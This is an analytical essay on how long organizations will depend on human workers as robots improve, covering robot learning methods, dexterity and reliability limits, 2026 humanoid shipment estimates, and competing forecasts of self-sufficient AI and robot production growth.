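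These ratios are possible only because the machines do most of the work alone. The company 1X, which began taking orders for a humanoid household robot in October 2025, planned to have its staff control the robot remotely for chores it couldn't do by itself. Someone who moves a robot's arms directly can operate only one robot at a time, so teleoperation changes where the workers for difficult tasks live but doesn't reduce the number needed. Today's robots also can't do many of those tasks even with a person controlling them.

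The operators in Manila have workplace bargaining power because a robot that needs help with one item in 25 will stop after 25 items on average if nobody frees it. But a clerk in the store can pick up the item, and the company can train other operators. Unlike the strikers in Flint, the operators can't occupy the place where the work happens. They are also helping to train the AI meant to replace them.

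Distance could matter more in enforcement. Bahrain's foreign police officers had few ties to the protesters they faced, but they still had to live in the country. Someone operating a robot from abroad would never meet the people on the screen and wouldn't have to fear them. But operators can see what their robots are doing, so it is harder to hide the purpose of the work from them than from someone who runs a single errand. They also need a working connection, and somebody near the robot has to charge and repair it.

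### What workers can still find out

A large project's purpose is easier to hide than its existence. Oak Ridge grew from farmland into a town of about 75,000 people in three years, and its neighbors noticed. Today satellites would photograph the site when it was still only foundations. People who see a project but don't know its purpose may ask about it, as journalists did about the cargo at Fos.

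Workers can also share what they know. People who do small online jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk have used a website called Turkopticon to review the customers who post the jobs and warn each other about bad ones. This works best when many people deal with the same customer. It would help less if each worker did one errand and didn't know who was doing the others.

The law gives closely directed workers some protection. JURIST argues that the more exactly an algorithm tells people what to do, the stronger their case for being classed as employees. In 2021, Britain's Supreme Court gave Uber drivers the right to the minimum wage largely because the company controlled them tightly, though courts in Amsterdam and France have since sided with Uber. Workers with employment rights have someone to sue, and in many countries they can join a union without losing their jobs. A marketplace also depends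 on ordinary banks and card companies, which a government can order to stop payments. These protections help little when the government itself is directing the workers.

An organization can hide the purpose of some jobs from the people who do them, but not of others. An electrician may never learn what a data center will compute, and a driver may not know what is in the container. But an officer who leads a family out of their home knows it is an eviction, even if the instructions in the officer's earpiece use another word, and a guard knows that the people behind the door are prisoners. Hiding the purpose is therefore most useful to an organization in building, maintenance and transport, and least useful in enforcement, where the organization most needs people to obey.

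## Why robots lag behind software

An organization with good enough robots would need neither loyal workers nor uninformed ones. For now, organizations still need people because robots are far behind the software that could control them. AI systems have begun to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but robots still struggle to button a shirt. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this pattern in the 1980s, when he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers like an adult and very hard to make them see and move like a one-year-old.

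How suddenly the lag could end depends on whether software or hardware is causing it. A company can send better software to every robot it owns in a day, but better robot hands have to be made in factories, where people still work.

### How a robot learns a task

Most factory robots don't learn anything. An engineer programs each movement in advance, and the robot repeats it. Newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers usually train one in four steps:

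1. They start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, so it can recognize a cup or a sleeve.
2. People control a robot by teleoperation, often by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies. They repeat a short task hundreds of times while a computer records the images and movements.
3. The model learns to imitate the operators by predicting what they did next.
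4. The robot practices by itself, and reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to success more likely.

In the simplest kind of imitation, training adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the recordings:

*‖π(o, ℓ) − a‖²*

Here *o* is what the robot's sensors recorded, *ℓ* is the instruction, *a* is what the operator did, and *π(o, ℓ)* is the action the model predicted. If the operator turned the wrist by 10 degrees and the model predicted 7 degrees, the squared error is 9.

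A model can predict well on average and still fail at the task. A small mistake puts the robot in a position no operator was ever in, so its next prediction is worse, and the errors accumulate. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the expected total error can grow with the square of a task's length, so doubling the length could quadruple it. Developers reduce this problem by having a person take over when the robot goes wrong and adding the recovery to the training data.

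Reinforcement learning can make a robot faster and more reliable than imitation alone. The American company Physical Intelligence used it to train a model released in November 2025. A second model estimated how much longer the robot needed to finish its task. If the estimate falls from 60 seconds to 40 after ten seconds of work, the robot is ten seconds ahead of the original estimate, so training favors the actions it just took.

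With this method, the company's robots made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. On the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number they completed per hour and cut their failure rate by about half. They succeeded at least 90 percent of the time on most tasks, but the company had trained them separately on each kind of task. An office worker's AI can switch from a contract to a spreadsheet without separate training for each.

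### Too few recordings of physical work

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but nobody has a comparable record of how people use their hands. In 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called this a "100,000-year data gap", because a person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model.

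Teleoperation can't close this gap quickly, because each hour of data takes an hour of somebody's work. In late 2025, the American startup Generalist AI announced that it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recordings of people and machines handling objects, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would need almost 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of recordings.

The other sources of data have their own problems. Videos of people working are plentiful, but they don't record how hard a hand squeezes. Robots have learned to walk and dance in simulation because computers can model the physics of those movements well. Simulation helps less with tying a cable, which involves friction and soft materials that are hard to model.

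Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering, such as hand-written programs for grasping, to make robots useful enough for companies to buy, and then having the robots collect data while they work. He has a stake in this approach because he co-founded a company whose package-sorting robots use it, but the arithmetic supports him. A million robots working 12 hours a day would record 100,000 years of data in about ten weeks. The data shortage could therefore last until robots become common and then end quickly.

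His comparison may also exaggerate the shortage. Robot models already get much of their general knowledge from text and images, and nobody knows how many hours of physical practice they need in addition.

### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, doubts that more recordings of the current kind would be enough to teach robots dexterity. Brooks has built robots for decades and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He points out that most robot hands still have two parallel fingers that open and close, like those of the 1960s, or use suction cups. No one has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry.

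The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. In one demonstration, a woman lit a match in a few seconds but took several times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips, even though she could still see the match and move her fingers normally.

A teleoperator is in a similar position. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that operators get no standard feedback about forces at the robot's wrist, have no sense of touch, and can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. Judging from videos, Holson guesses that the robots are accurate to within one to three centimeters, which is enough to fold towels but not to start a nut on a bolt.

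Brooks argues that the success of speech recognition, which developers might credit to more data, also depended on engineers processing the sound first. They used what telephone companies had learned about which parts of a voice people need to understand it. There is no such body of knowledge about touch, so he thinks companies that train robots mainly on video are leaving out the most important information.

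Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for some customers and investors. Still, some of his opponents have accepted part of the argument by adding touch sensors to their machines. In 2025, Amazon introduced a robot that uses force sensors to push items into crowded storage bins. It could handle about three quarters of the items in the company's warehouses, and people dealt with the rest.

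### Whether the body or the brain is the main limit

In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about why robots lag behind software. Lee emphasizes hands, energy use and repairs. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, and she believes the same was true of driverless cars.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that hardware is not the bottleneck. He notes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but could not see or think. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which is much cruder than a modern robot hand. Binder concludes that machines can do skilled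 physical work if something competent controls them.

Surgery supports Binder's argument, because surgeons stitched wounds for two decades with robots that gave them almost no sense of touch. It also supports Lee's, since such a robot costs around $2 million and many of its instruments are usable only 10 to 18 times. The hook is a weaker example because its wearer feels the pull of the cable that closes it, and so has some of the force feedback that Holson says teleoperators lack.

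The simplest way to tell whether a robot's body or its software is holding it back is to let a person operate it. If the person can do a task through the robot, the body is good enough for that task and only the software is missing.

Holson had listed fifteen household challenges for robots, and Physical Intelligence tried several in December 2025. After a few hours of training data for each, its robots did tasks such as using a key and washing a greasy pan, succeeding in about half of their attempts on average. They didn't try to hang up a dress shirt with a sleeve inside out, because their gripper was too wide for the sleeve. Software had brought progress within months on tasks that Brooks used to illustrate how far behind robots were, but no software could have made that gripper fit into the sleeve.

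An organization can also change the task to suit the robot. Lee suggests that robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if machines had bigger knobs, and Binder would mount tools directly on robot arms. Such changes are fairly easy in a new factory but much harder in an old power station or the crawl space under a house, where people would first have to rebuild what the robot is meant to work on. Better software alone would therefore probably weaken the human check first in places the organization designs itself, and later in maintenance of older equipment and searches of people's homes.

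### Thousands of repetitions

A robot that performs a task every 30 seconds performs it 960 times in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds 99 percent of the time, it fails about ten times a shift. At 99.9 percent it fails about once a shift, and at 99.99 percent about once every ten shifts. A viewer can't tell these robots apart from a flawless five-minute demonstration, although the first needs somebody nearby and the last hardly does.

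The later improvements can also take the longest. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, but that predicting when it would reach 99.99 percent proved very hard.

One of the longest factory trials of a humanoid robot ended in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Robots made by the American company Figure took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them in a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. The humanoids loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. Figure's target was to place over 99 percent of them correctly in each shift. At exactly 99 percent, about 900 parts would have been misplaced. The humanoids were doing the work of Lee's parts carrier, who already had little leverage.

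In a more recent eight-hour trial in China, a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The trial was too short to rule out occasional failures. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.13 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of finishing it without a mistake, yet would fail about once every 2.7 hours on average. The trial also involved only one repetitive factory job, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well a robot could find an unfamiliar fault in a pump.

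### Batteries, repairs and falls

Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The estimate assumes the robot works around the clock and as fast as the person. The popular G1 humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree runs for about two hours on a charge. If a robot spent half its time charging and worked at half a person's speed, it would take 24 weeks to pay for itself, which would still be a bargain.

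Short battery life is a minor problem in a building with chargers, and some humanoids can already change their own batteries. It matters more at a remote mine or in a street full of protesters, where the robot has to carry all the energy it needs or depend on someone to bring more.

Wear is a bigger problem for Binder's estimate. A robot that does $15 worth of work an hour and wears out after 1,000 hours has produced $15,000 of labor, half of what it cost. Lee gives the example of an elbow motor that grinds down within a week, which sends the robot back to the factory. Worn parts have to be replaced because they don't heal the way a cut finger does. At BMW, the part of Figure's robots that failed most often was the forearm, which was packed with motors, sensors and wiring.

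How often robots break down also determines how many people a fleet needs. Suppose a thousand robots work 20 hours a day and each repair takes a mechanic two hours. If each robot breaks down once every 1,000 working hours, or 50 days, five mechanics can handle the repairs. If each breaks down about once a week, the fleet needs 36. Making the robots that much more reliable would eliminate most of the mechanics' jobs, even if no robot ever learned to repair another.

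Walking robots can also hurt the people around them. Cutting the power stops a fixed arm but makes a walking robot fall over. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and materials, is eight times as heavy and its center of mass is twice as high, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy. Scientific American reported that Brooks advised people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-size walking robot. Keeping people that far away makes the robot much less useful in places built for people, where it is designed to work.

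Safety rules delay humanoid robots more in a warehouse than they would in a crackdown. An employer who has to keep workers safe may wait years for agreed standards, while a government willing to injure prisoners could ignore those standards. The government would still need robots that could grip a struggling person without falling over.

### Robots at work in late 2026

Industrial robots are common. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 59 percent of them in China, and the number in use rose by 9 percent to a record 5 million. That is more than twice as many as seven years earlier. They have taken over a lot of welding, painting and lifting, but a welding robot is fixed in place, so it can't take over the work of the mechanic who services it.

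Humanoids are far fewer, and estimates of how many shipped in the first half of 2026 vary. The lowest, about 19,100, comes from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, cited in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026).

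Two Chinese industry bodies report much higher figures. One says Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 humanoid robots, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The other, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, puts China's shipments at more than 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

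The three research firms also estimated shipments by the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, which shows where they disagree:

| Research firm | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | about 8,400 | about 5,900 | about 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | about 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 |

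IDC has the highest total of the three but the lowest figure for Unitree, so it must be counting about twice as many robots from smaller companies as the other two do. If the largest estimates for AgiBot and Unitree are right, other makers would have had to ship more than 23,000 robots for the total to reach 40,000.

The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, Werner reports in *Omdia*, but the International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. AgiBot's range, according to Werner, includes half-size models and robots on wheels, and a count can include or exclude them. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) explains that its count covers robots taller than 140 centimeters, which would leave out Unitree's G1, at about 130. Reuters' *Humanoid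 robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) adds that the federation also excludes consumer and military models but doesn't require legs.

Robot counts also depend on whether they cover robots built, shipped or sold. Unitree's prospectus lists 5,716 humanoids built in 2025, 5,511 shipped and 5,215 sold, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026). These differences are small, but they can grow when production is rising fast. By August 2026, Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total, according to *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (Gasgoo, 2026). The Committee of 100 didn't say how it counted, so the research firms' range of 19,000 to 25,000 is a safer guide.

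None of these figures is a count of robots doing paid work. Counterpoint estimates that more than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went to entertainment, research and training-data collection, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000. According to Nexithon Technologies, an HSBC analyst attributes about half of Chinese demand to factories. Counterpoint and the analyst may classify robots differently, since a factory can buy a robot mainly to collect data.

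Customers' own numbers are much smaller. The federation's secretary general told Reuters that carmakers are testing humanoids in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" per company. UBTECH, a Chinese company that sells mainly to manufacturers, sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working.

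The American company Agility Robotics has had to disclose more than most robot makers because it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies reviewed its filings and its customers' statements. Agility earned $174,362 in the first half of the year and sold no robots. Its humanoid, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 plastic bins since 2024 at the logistics company GXO's warehouse in Georgia, where Agility lists three robots. Agility reports about 98 percent accuracy while the robots are on task. Its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in total, about as much as 32 full-time employees work in a year.

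Even these counts are uncertain. Agility lists eight Digits at the American plants of Schaeffler, a German parts maker, but Schaeffler says it has three. GXO plans to use Digits at two more warehouses in 2027 and has signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 robots from another company, Apptronik. But GXO's chief executive said humanoids had not yet earned back their cost and that he expected this to take a couple more years.

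At the end of 2026, a company or government whose workers refused couldn't have replaced many of them with humanoids, even if it had bought every one on the market. An organization outside China would also have had to rely on Chinese suppliers, who made about 95 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, by IDC's count. Those suppliers or their government could have refused to sell, so by buying robots the organization would have replaced some of its dependence on workers with dependence on a foreign supplier.

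### The last few percent of a task

Lee expects companies to expand by using specialized robots for 95 to 99 percent of a job and having someone like the parts carrier do the rest.

Such a person often has to be there all day for very little work. Suppose a production line handles 1,000 parts an hour and the machines get 99 percent of them right. Fixing the other ten, at two minutes each, takes 20 minutes. But the failures come at unpredictable times, and the line stops until someone deals with them. A worker could look after two such lines in the same building, but not two that are fifty kilometers apart. Teleoperation helps when a robot has dropped something it can still reach, but not when its own arm has broken.

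Many of these tasks remain because nobody has had a good reason to automate them. A jam that takes ten minutes to clear once a week takes less than nine hours of work a year, or about $350 at $40 an hour. A manager wouldn't spend $100,000 on a machine to save that much, but might if they feared that workers would refuse to clear the jam, since the machine would then protect the output of the whole line. AI could also make such a machine cheaper to design. Workers have leverage from tasks like this partly because their employers haven't yet worried that they might refuse to do them.

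Sometimes the employer can remove the task altogether. Around 2018, a Tesla robot that was supposed to place fiberglass mats on battery packs couldn't pick up the fluffy material reliably. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, later said that engineers had tested cars with and without the mats, found no difference, and stopped using them. An organization that wanted to depend less on its workers would check which other tasks it could drop, though few are as dispensable as this one.

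Binder argues that a few tasks machines can't do would not hold back an automated economy for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. He expects somebody to have automated that task by then.

His answer is about how much the economy could produce, and it assumes that people will do the remaining work. If those workers refused, people freed from other jobs could quickly take over carrying parts, but they would need training before they could repair the robots.

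## How long the need for human hands may last

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee have seen the same robots, but their estimates of when machines will be able to do without people differ by at least 40 years. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance that it happens within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

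Forecasts of self-sufficient AI concern an extreme case, in which AI would carry on even if every human died. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra calls this a late milestone and thinks weaker milestones will probably matter more for policy. An organization can escape the human check on a particular action much sooner, because it only has to replace the people who would refuse that action.

### Where the forty years come from

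Cotra and Lee agree more about software than their predicted dates suggest. Cotra recalled a tweet in which Lee wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he expected it to lack enough bodies.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a first working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. By a working prototype he means a machine with all the characteristics of a human worker, including endurance. If the whole process takes 50 years, the prototype is roughly 30 to 40 years away. Subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate, but it shows that Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about when a good enough robot will exist, and less about how fast factories could copy it.

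Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone accepted a robot body as equal to a human one and production was doubling each year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. Lee granted that costs fall predictably once manufacturing starts growing. But he didn't think anyone could predict when robots would become reliable and cheap to repair, just as nobody could predict the last improvements in driverless cars.

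Cotra's forecast relies on AI speeding up its own development first. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, she guesses that AI will be able to make some progress in AI research without people in the next couple of years, and will contribute more to it than people do a couple of years later. Within another year, she guesses, AI will do better without people than with them. She expects the resulting systems to learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data than today's systems need. Automating mines and chip factories would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. In *Self-sufficient AI*, published in January, Cotra (2026) had called self-sufficiency plausible within five to ten years.

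She also allows for a path without humanoid robots, in which very intelligent AI systems might direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades. He compares the human body to a bird. Airplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that lands on a branch or uses as little energy as a bird does.

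Lee's examples of slow progress, such as sidewalk robots, come from years when people did nearly all the engineering, so they may be a poor guide to a period when AI does much of it. But even better engineers would have to wait for factories and permits, and they would need time to learn which parts wear out first. Cotra's ten-year timeline also has to cover every mine, chip factory and supplier that AI depends on, and ten years seems short for all of that. Still, if the software arrives in ten years, 30 or more seems long to wait for a capable robot.

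### What other forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey of a larger panel in April and May 2026. The survey asked instead when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the experts' median answer was 2050.

The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. An AI that can't do physical work could meet this definition, so the answers concern when office workers will no longer be needed. If physical work takes longer to automate, the panel's median implies that manual workers will still be necessary after 2050. These views may be changing, though. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that experts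 and experienced forecasters expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, give earlier dates for specific physical tasks. On the question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, 19 people gave an estimate of August 2030. On another question, 53 people expected a reliable, general household robot in August 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038 (Metaculus, 2024). Sixteen people gave the same month for general-purpose robots that can build a small house by themselves.

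These groups are small and self-selected, so the exact months mean little. Their dates are still much closer to Cotra's than to Lee's. However, a robot that has built one house is only a prototype, and Lee would add at least ten years before such robots became common.

### How fast machines could build more machines

Two sets of calculations address that second stage. Forethought's research note on the industrial explosion, the source of the tenfold estimate for AI-directed labor, uses two methods to estimate how quickly the number of robots could double once they no longer needed human help.

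The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought prints both figures in billions, evidently by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) If everything they produced were more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years:

*5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years*

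Forethought then adjusts the result. The doubling time would be longer if it accounted for wages and for complex factories, which can take more than a year to build. But automated factories could run day and night, and skillful AI management might make them two to four times as productive. Forethought's final estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

The second method asks how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock would do three times as much, and twice as much again if AI controlled it as well as the most productive workers control their bodies. It would therefore do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months:

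*100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years*

This estimate is too fast, Forethought explains, because the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of its factory. A company might normally spread that cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the company would have to recover it in one year, which would make this part of the price ten times as high. Allowing for this and for the difficulty of building factories quickly lengthens the estimate to one or two years. Free design and planning by AI might then halve that time.

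Forethought puts less weight on the second method, and elsewhere in the same appendix it gives the initial doubling time as "a few years, rather than months or decades". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, but during that time companies bought only as many as they had a use for.

Another weakness of the first method is that American factories make not only machine tools but also goods that can't be used to build robots, such as cheese and medicine. Damon Binder's calculation avoids this problem by tracking what each industry needs from all the others.

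### Binder's tables

Binder uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the rest. The method has four steps:

1. Work out what each industry uses up to make a dollar's worth of goods.
2. Add the buildings and machines it needs, and how fast they wear out.
3. Replace its workers with robots and computers, and count these as further things the economy has to make.
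4. Reinvest all output, and find the mix of industries in which everything can grow at the same rate without anything running short.

With a single industry, the growth rate would be:

*g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k*

For each dollar of output, *a* is the cost of materials, *d* is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and *k* is the value of the equipment needed. If *a* is 40 cents, *d* is 5 cents and *k* is 80 cents, 55 cents is left for new equipment. The industry then grows at a rate of 0.55 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.69 a year, and doubles in one year. Binder solves the same problem for all the industries together and also gets a doubling time of about a year.

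If an automated economy reinvested half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly, mainly because it consumes about four fifths of what it produces. There is little point in building many more factories when nobody is available to work in them, but robots would remove this limit.

Binder's longer series of posts tests how much this depends on the details. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the modeled economy doubles in 9 to 14 months, allowing for construction delays and poorer ores. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive raises the doubling time to just over two years, even if factories keep today's hours. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* starts from today's economy, with too many shops and too few machine-tool makers. Energy production then takes about four years to double after full automation,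 and about two more to double again. The model has about 20 million robots by the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth.

Growth could also be faster. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if producers redesigned their methods for cheap robot labor. A 1947-style steel mill that needed fifty workers but little machinery might then be a better investment than a modern mill that needs five workers.

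Readers of the first part questioned whether chip production could keep up, given its complexity and long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment required and that producers could make up for delays by building more, but conceded that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in the data. This gap is serious because a table of purchases doesn't include chip engineers' unwritten knowledge, which Lee stresses.

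Both calculations assume that AI can already control robots about as well as people control their bodies. Binder also assumes that the research needed to create robot workers is finished. The calculations therefore leave out most of what Cotra and Lee disagree about. They give some reason to think that Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for producing the robots is too long, but they can't be used to estimate when that period would start.

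### From 50,000 robots to 100 million

People in ordinary factories, not robots, will build most of the next few million robots, so how long human hands are needed depends heavily on how fast those factories expand. In mid-2026, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of that year's humanoid shipments in China from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). China makes nearly all the world's humanoids, so 50,000 is a reasonable starting point for estimating the effect of that expansion.

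If yearly output is multiplied by *r* each year, the total made by the end of the *n*th year after 2026 is:

*50,000 × (rⁿ⁺¹ − 1) ÷ (r − 1)*

With yearly doubling, *r* is 2, and after ten years the total is 50,000 × 2,047, or about 102 million.

| Growth in yearly output | Robots made in 2030 | Year the total passes 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 200,000 | 2045 |
| Doubles every year | 800,000 | 2036 |
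| Triples every year | about 4 million | 2033 |

The growth rate matters far more than the starting point. If companies made only 25,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled production every year, the total made would reach 100 million in 2037, one year later than if they had started with 50,000. Disputes about how many robots companies shipped therefore matter less for long-range forecasts than they seem to.

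Wear also matters less when output grows quickly, because most of the robots in use are new. If output doubled every year and each robot lasted five years, about 99 million would be in use at the end of 2036. If each lasted two years, there would be about 77 million, and the number in use would pass 100 million a year later. But if each lasted only a week, about a million would be in use.

The calculation leaves out what the robots can do. A hundred million machines that can only carry boxes couldn't run a power station. The calculation also assumes enough demand for the robots. Output of robot arms, a mature product, has recently doubled only about every eight years.

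In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organization Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine what could limit production even if buyers wanted every robot they could get. They suppose that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough of some types for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

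They conclude that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The lower range falls between the table's figures for doubling and tripling. Making 10 million a year would require factories totaling about 20 times the size of Tesla's Texas plant, with 40,000 workers to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

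The workers who build the robots could refuse to, which would help everyone whose job the robots might take. But they may have little reason to refuse, because building a warehouse robot is much like building a car, even though the same robot might guard a prison a few years later.

Cheaper robots would speed up the change. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) assumes that costs fall by 20 percent each time production doubles, as they did for solar panels. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000. In other industries, the fall per doubling has ranged from 5 to 40 percent. At 5 percent, the same robot would still cost about $60,000.

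### One task in 20

Binder claims that production could grow twentyfold while people still did one task in 20. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 20 tasks, with five workers on each. If machines take over 19 of the tasks, the 95 people who did them can move to the last one. That task then has 20 times as many workers, so production can grow twentyfold before the economy runs short of them. At one doubling a year, that would happen after about 4.3 years, unless somebody had automated the last task by then.

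The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build a similar limit into their model of automation. They treat every task as essential, so "weak links" constrain the whole economy, and even an infinite amount of the automated tasks would produce only finite output. Binder also accepts that there is a ceiling, so his conclusion depends on the last task being possible to automate within a few years, which the input-output tables can't show.

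However much the economy had grown, the people doing the last task could still stop it by refusing to work, but their leverage would depend on how easily they could be replaced. At first, only five people are needed and 95 are looking for work, so an employer could replace all five strikers nineteen times over. After a twentyfold expansion, all 100 are doing the task, so nobody is left to replace them, and each accounts for twenty times as much output as a worker did before the other tasks were automated. Their power would be greatest just before it ended, since everyone who profited from the growth would want a machine that could do the task.

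The example may be more favorable to workers than reality. It assumes that the economy keeps growing until everyone is needed, but a ruler could halt growth and keep 95 people in reserve. It also assumes that anybody can learn the last task. If the task were repairing chip-making machines, the original five would have great leverage from the start.

### Which work would stop needing people first

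The human check won't end everywhere at once. Machines will probably replace workers first where the owner can design the site around the machines and mistakes do little damage. Replacing workers will take longest where the work is scattered, the equipment is old, and faults are rare but serious.

| Work | When the check may end | Why | Sign to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing from a distance | Already weak | A few people operate many drones | Operators per drone |
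| Carrying and packing | Early | Repetitive work on flat floors | Shifts that robots finish without help |
| Building new data centers | Fairly early | Designers can plan for machines | Person-years of labor per megawatt |
| Repairing existing plants | Later | Old equipment, unfamiliar faults | Days a site runs with nobody there |
| Work at remote mines, on poles and in crawl spaces | Late | Too little work in each place to pay for a machine | Remote sites with no staff |
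| Searching homes and detaining people | Late, but perhaps suddenly | Needs skill more than numbers | Robots that can restrain someone unaided |

This order is a judgment, and some forecasters would place particular jobs earlier or later. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Nathan Metzger calls it nearly inevitable that several companies will be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. On the same page, Rivière points out that eliminating seven million such jobs would take a lot of robots. If one robot working day and night replaced four people, replacing them all would take 1.75 million robots, more than yearly doubling would produce in total by the end of 2030.

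Enforcement is different because a ruler needs relatively few machines for it. At the ratio of force to population that Britain used in Malaya, controlling ten million people takes 200,000 soldiers and police. If production doubled every year, the world would make that many humanoids in 2028 alone. They couldn't do the job, since today's robots can't hold someone who struggles. But if better software gave them that ability, a government that already owned enough of them for other purposes could replace much of its police force within weeks, and its officers might have no warning that refusing orders would soon no longer matter.

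### Signs of decline

Cotra and Lee would watch mostly the same things over the next few years, including the number and capabilities of humanoid robots. Lee pays particular attention to the robots' cost and how easily owners can repair them. Cotra would like a graph of how fast robotic hands are improving. She would also ask whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million, because the answer would show whether the problem is knowledge or money.

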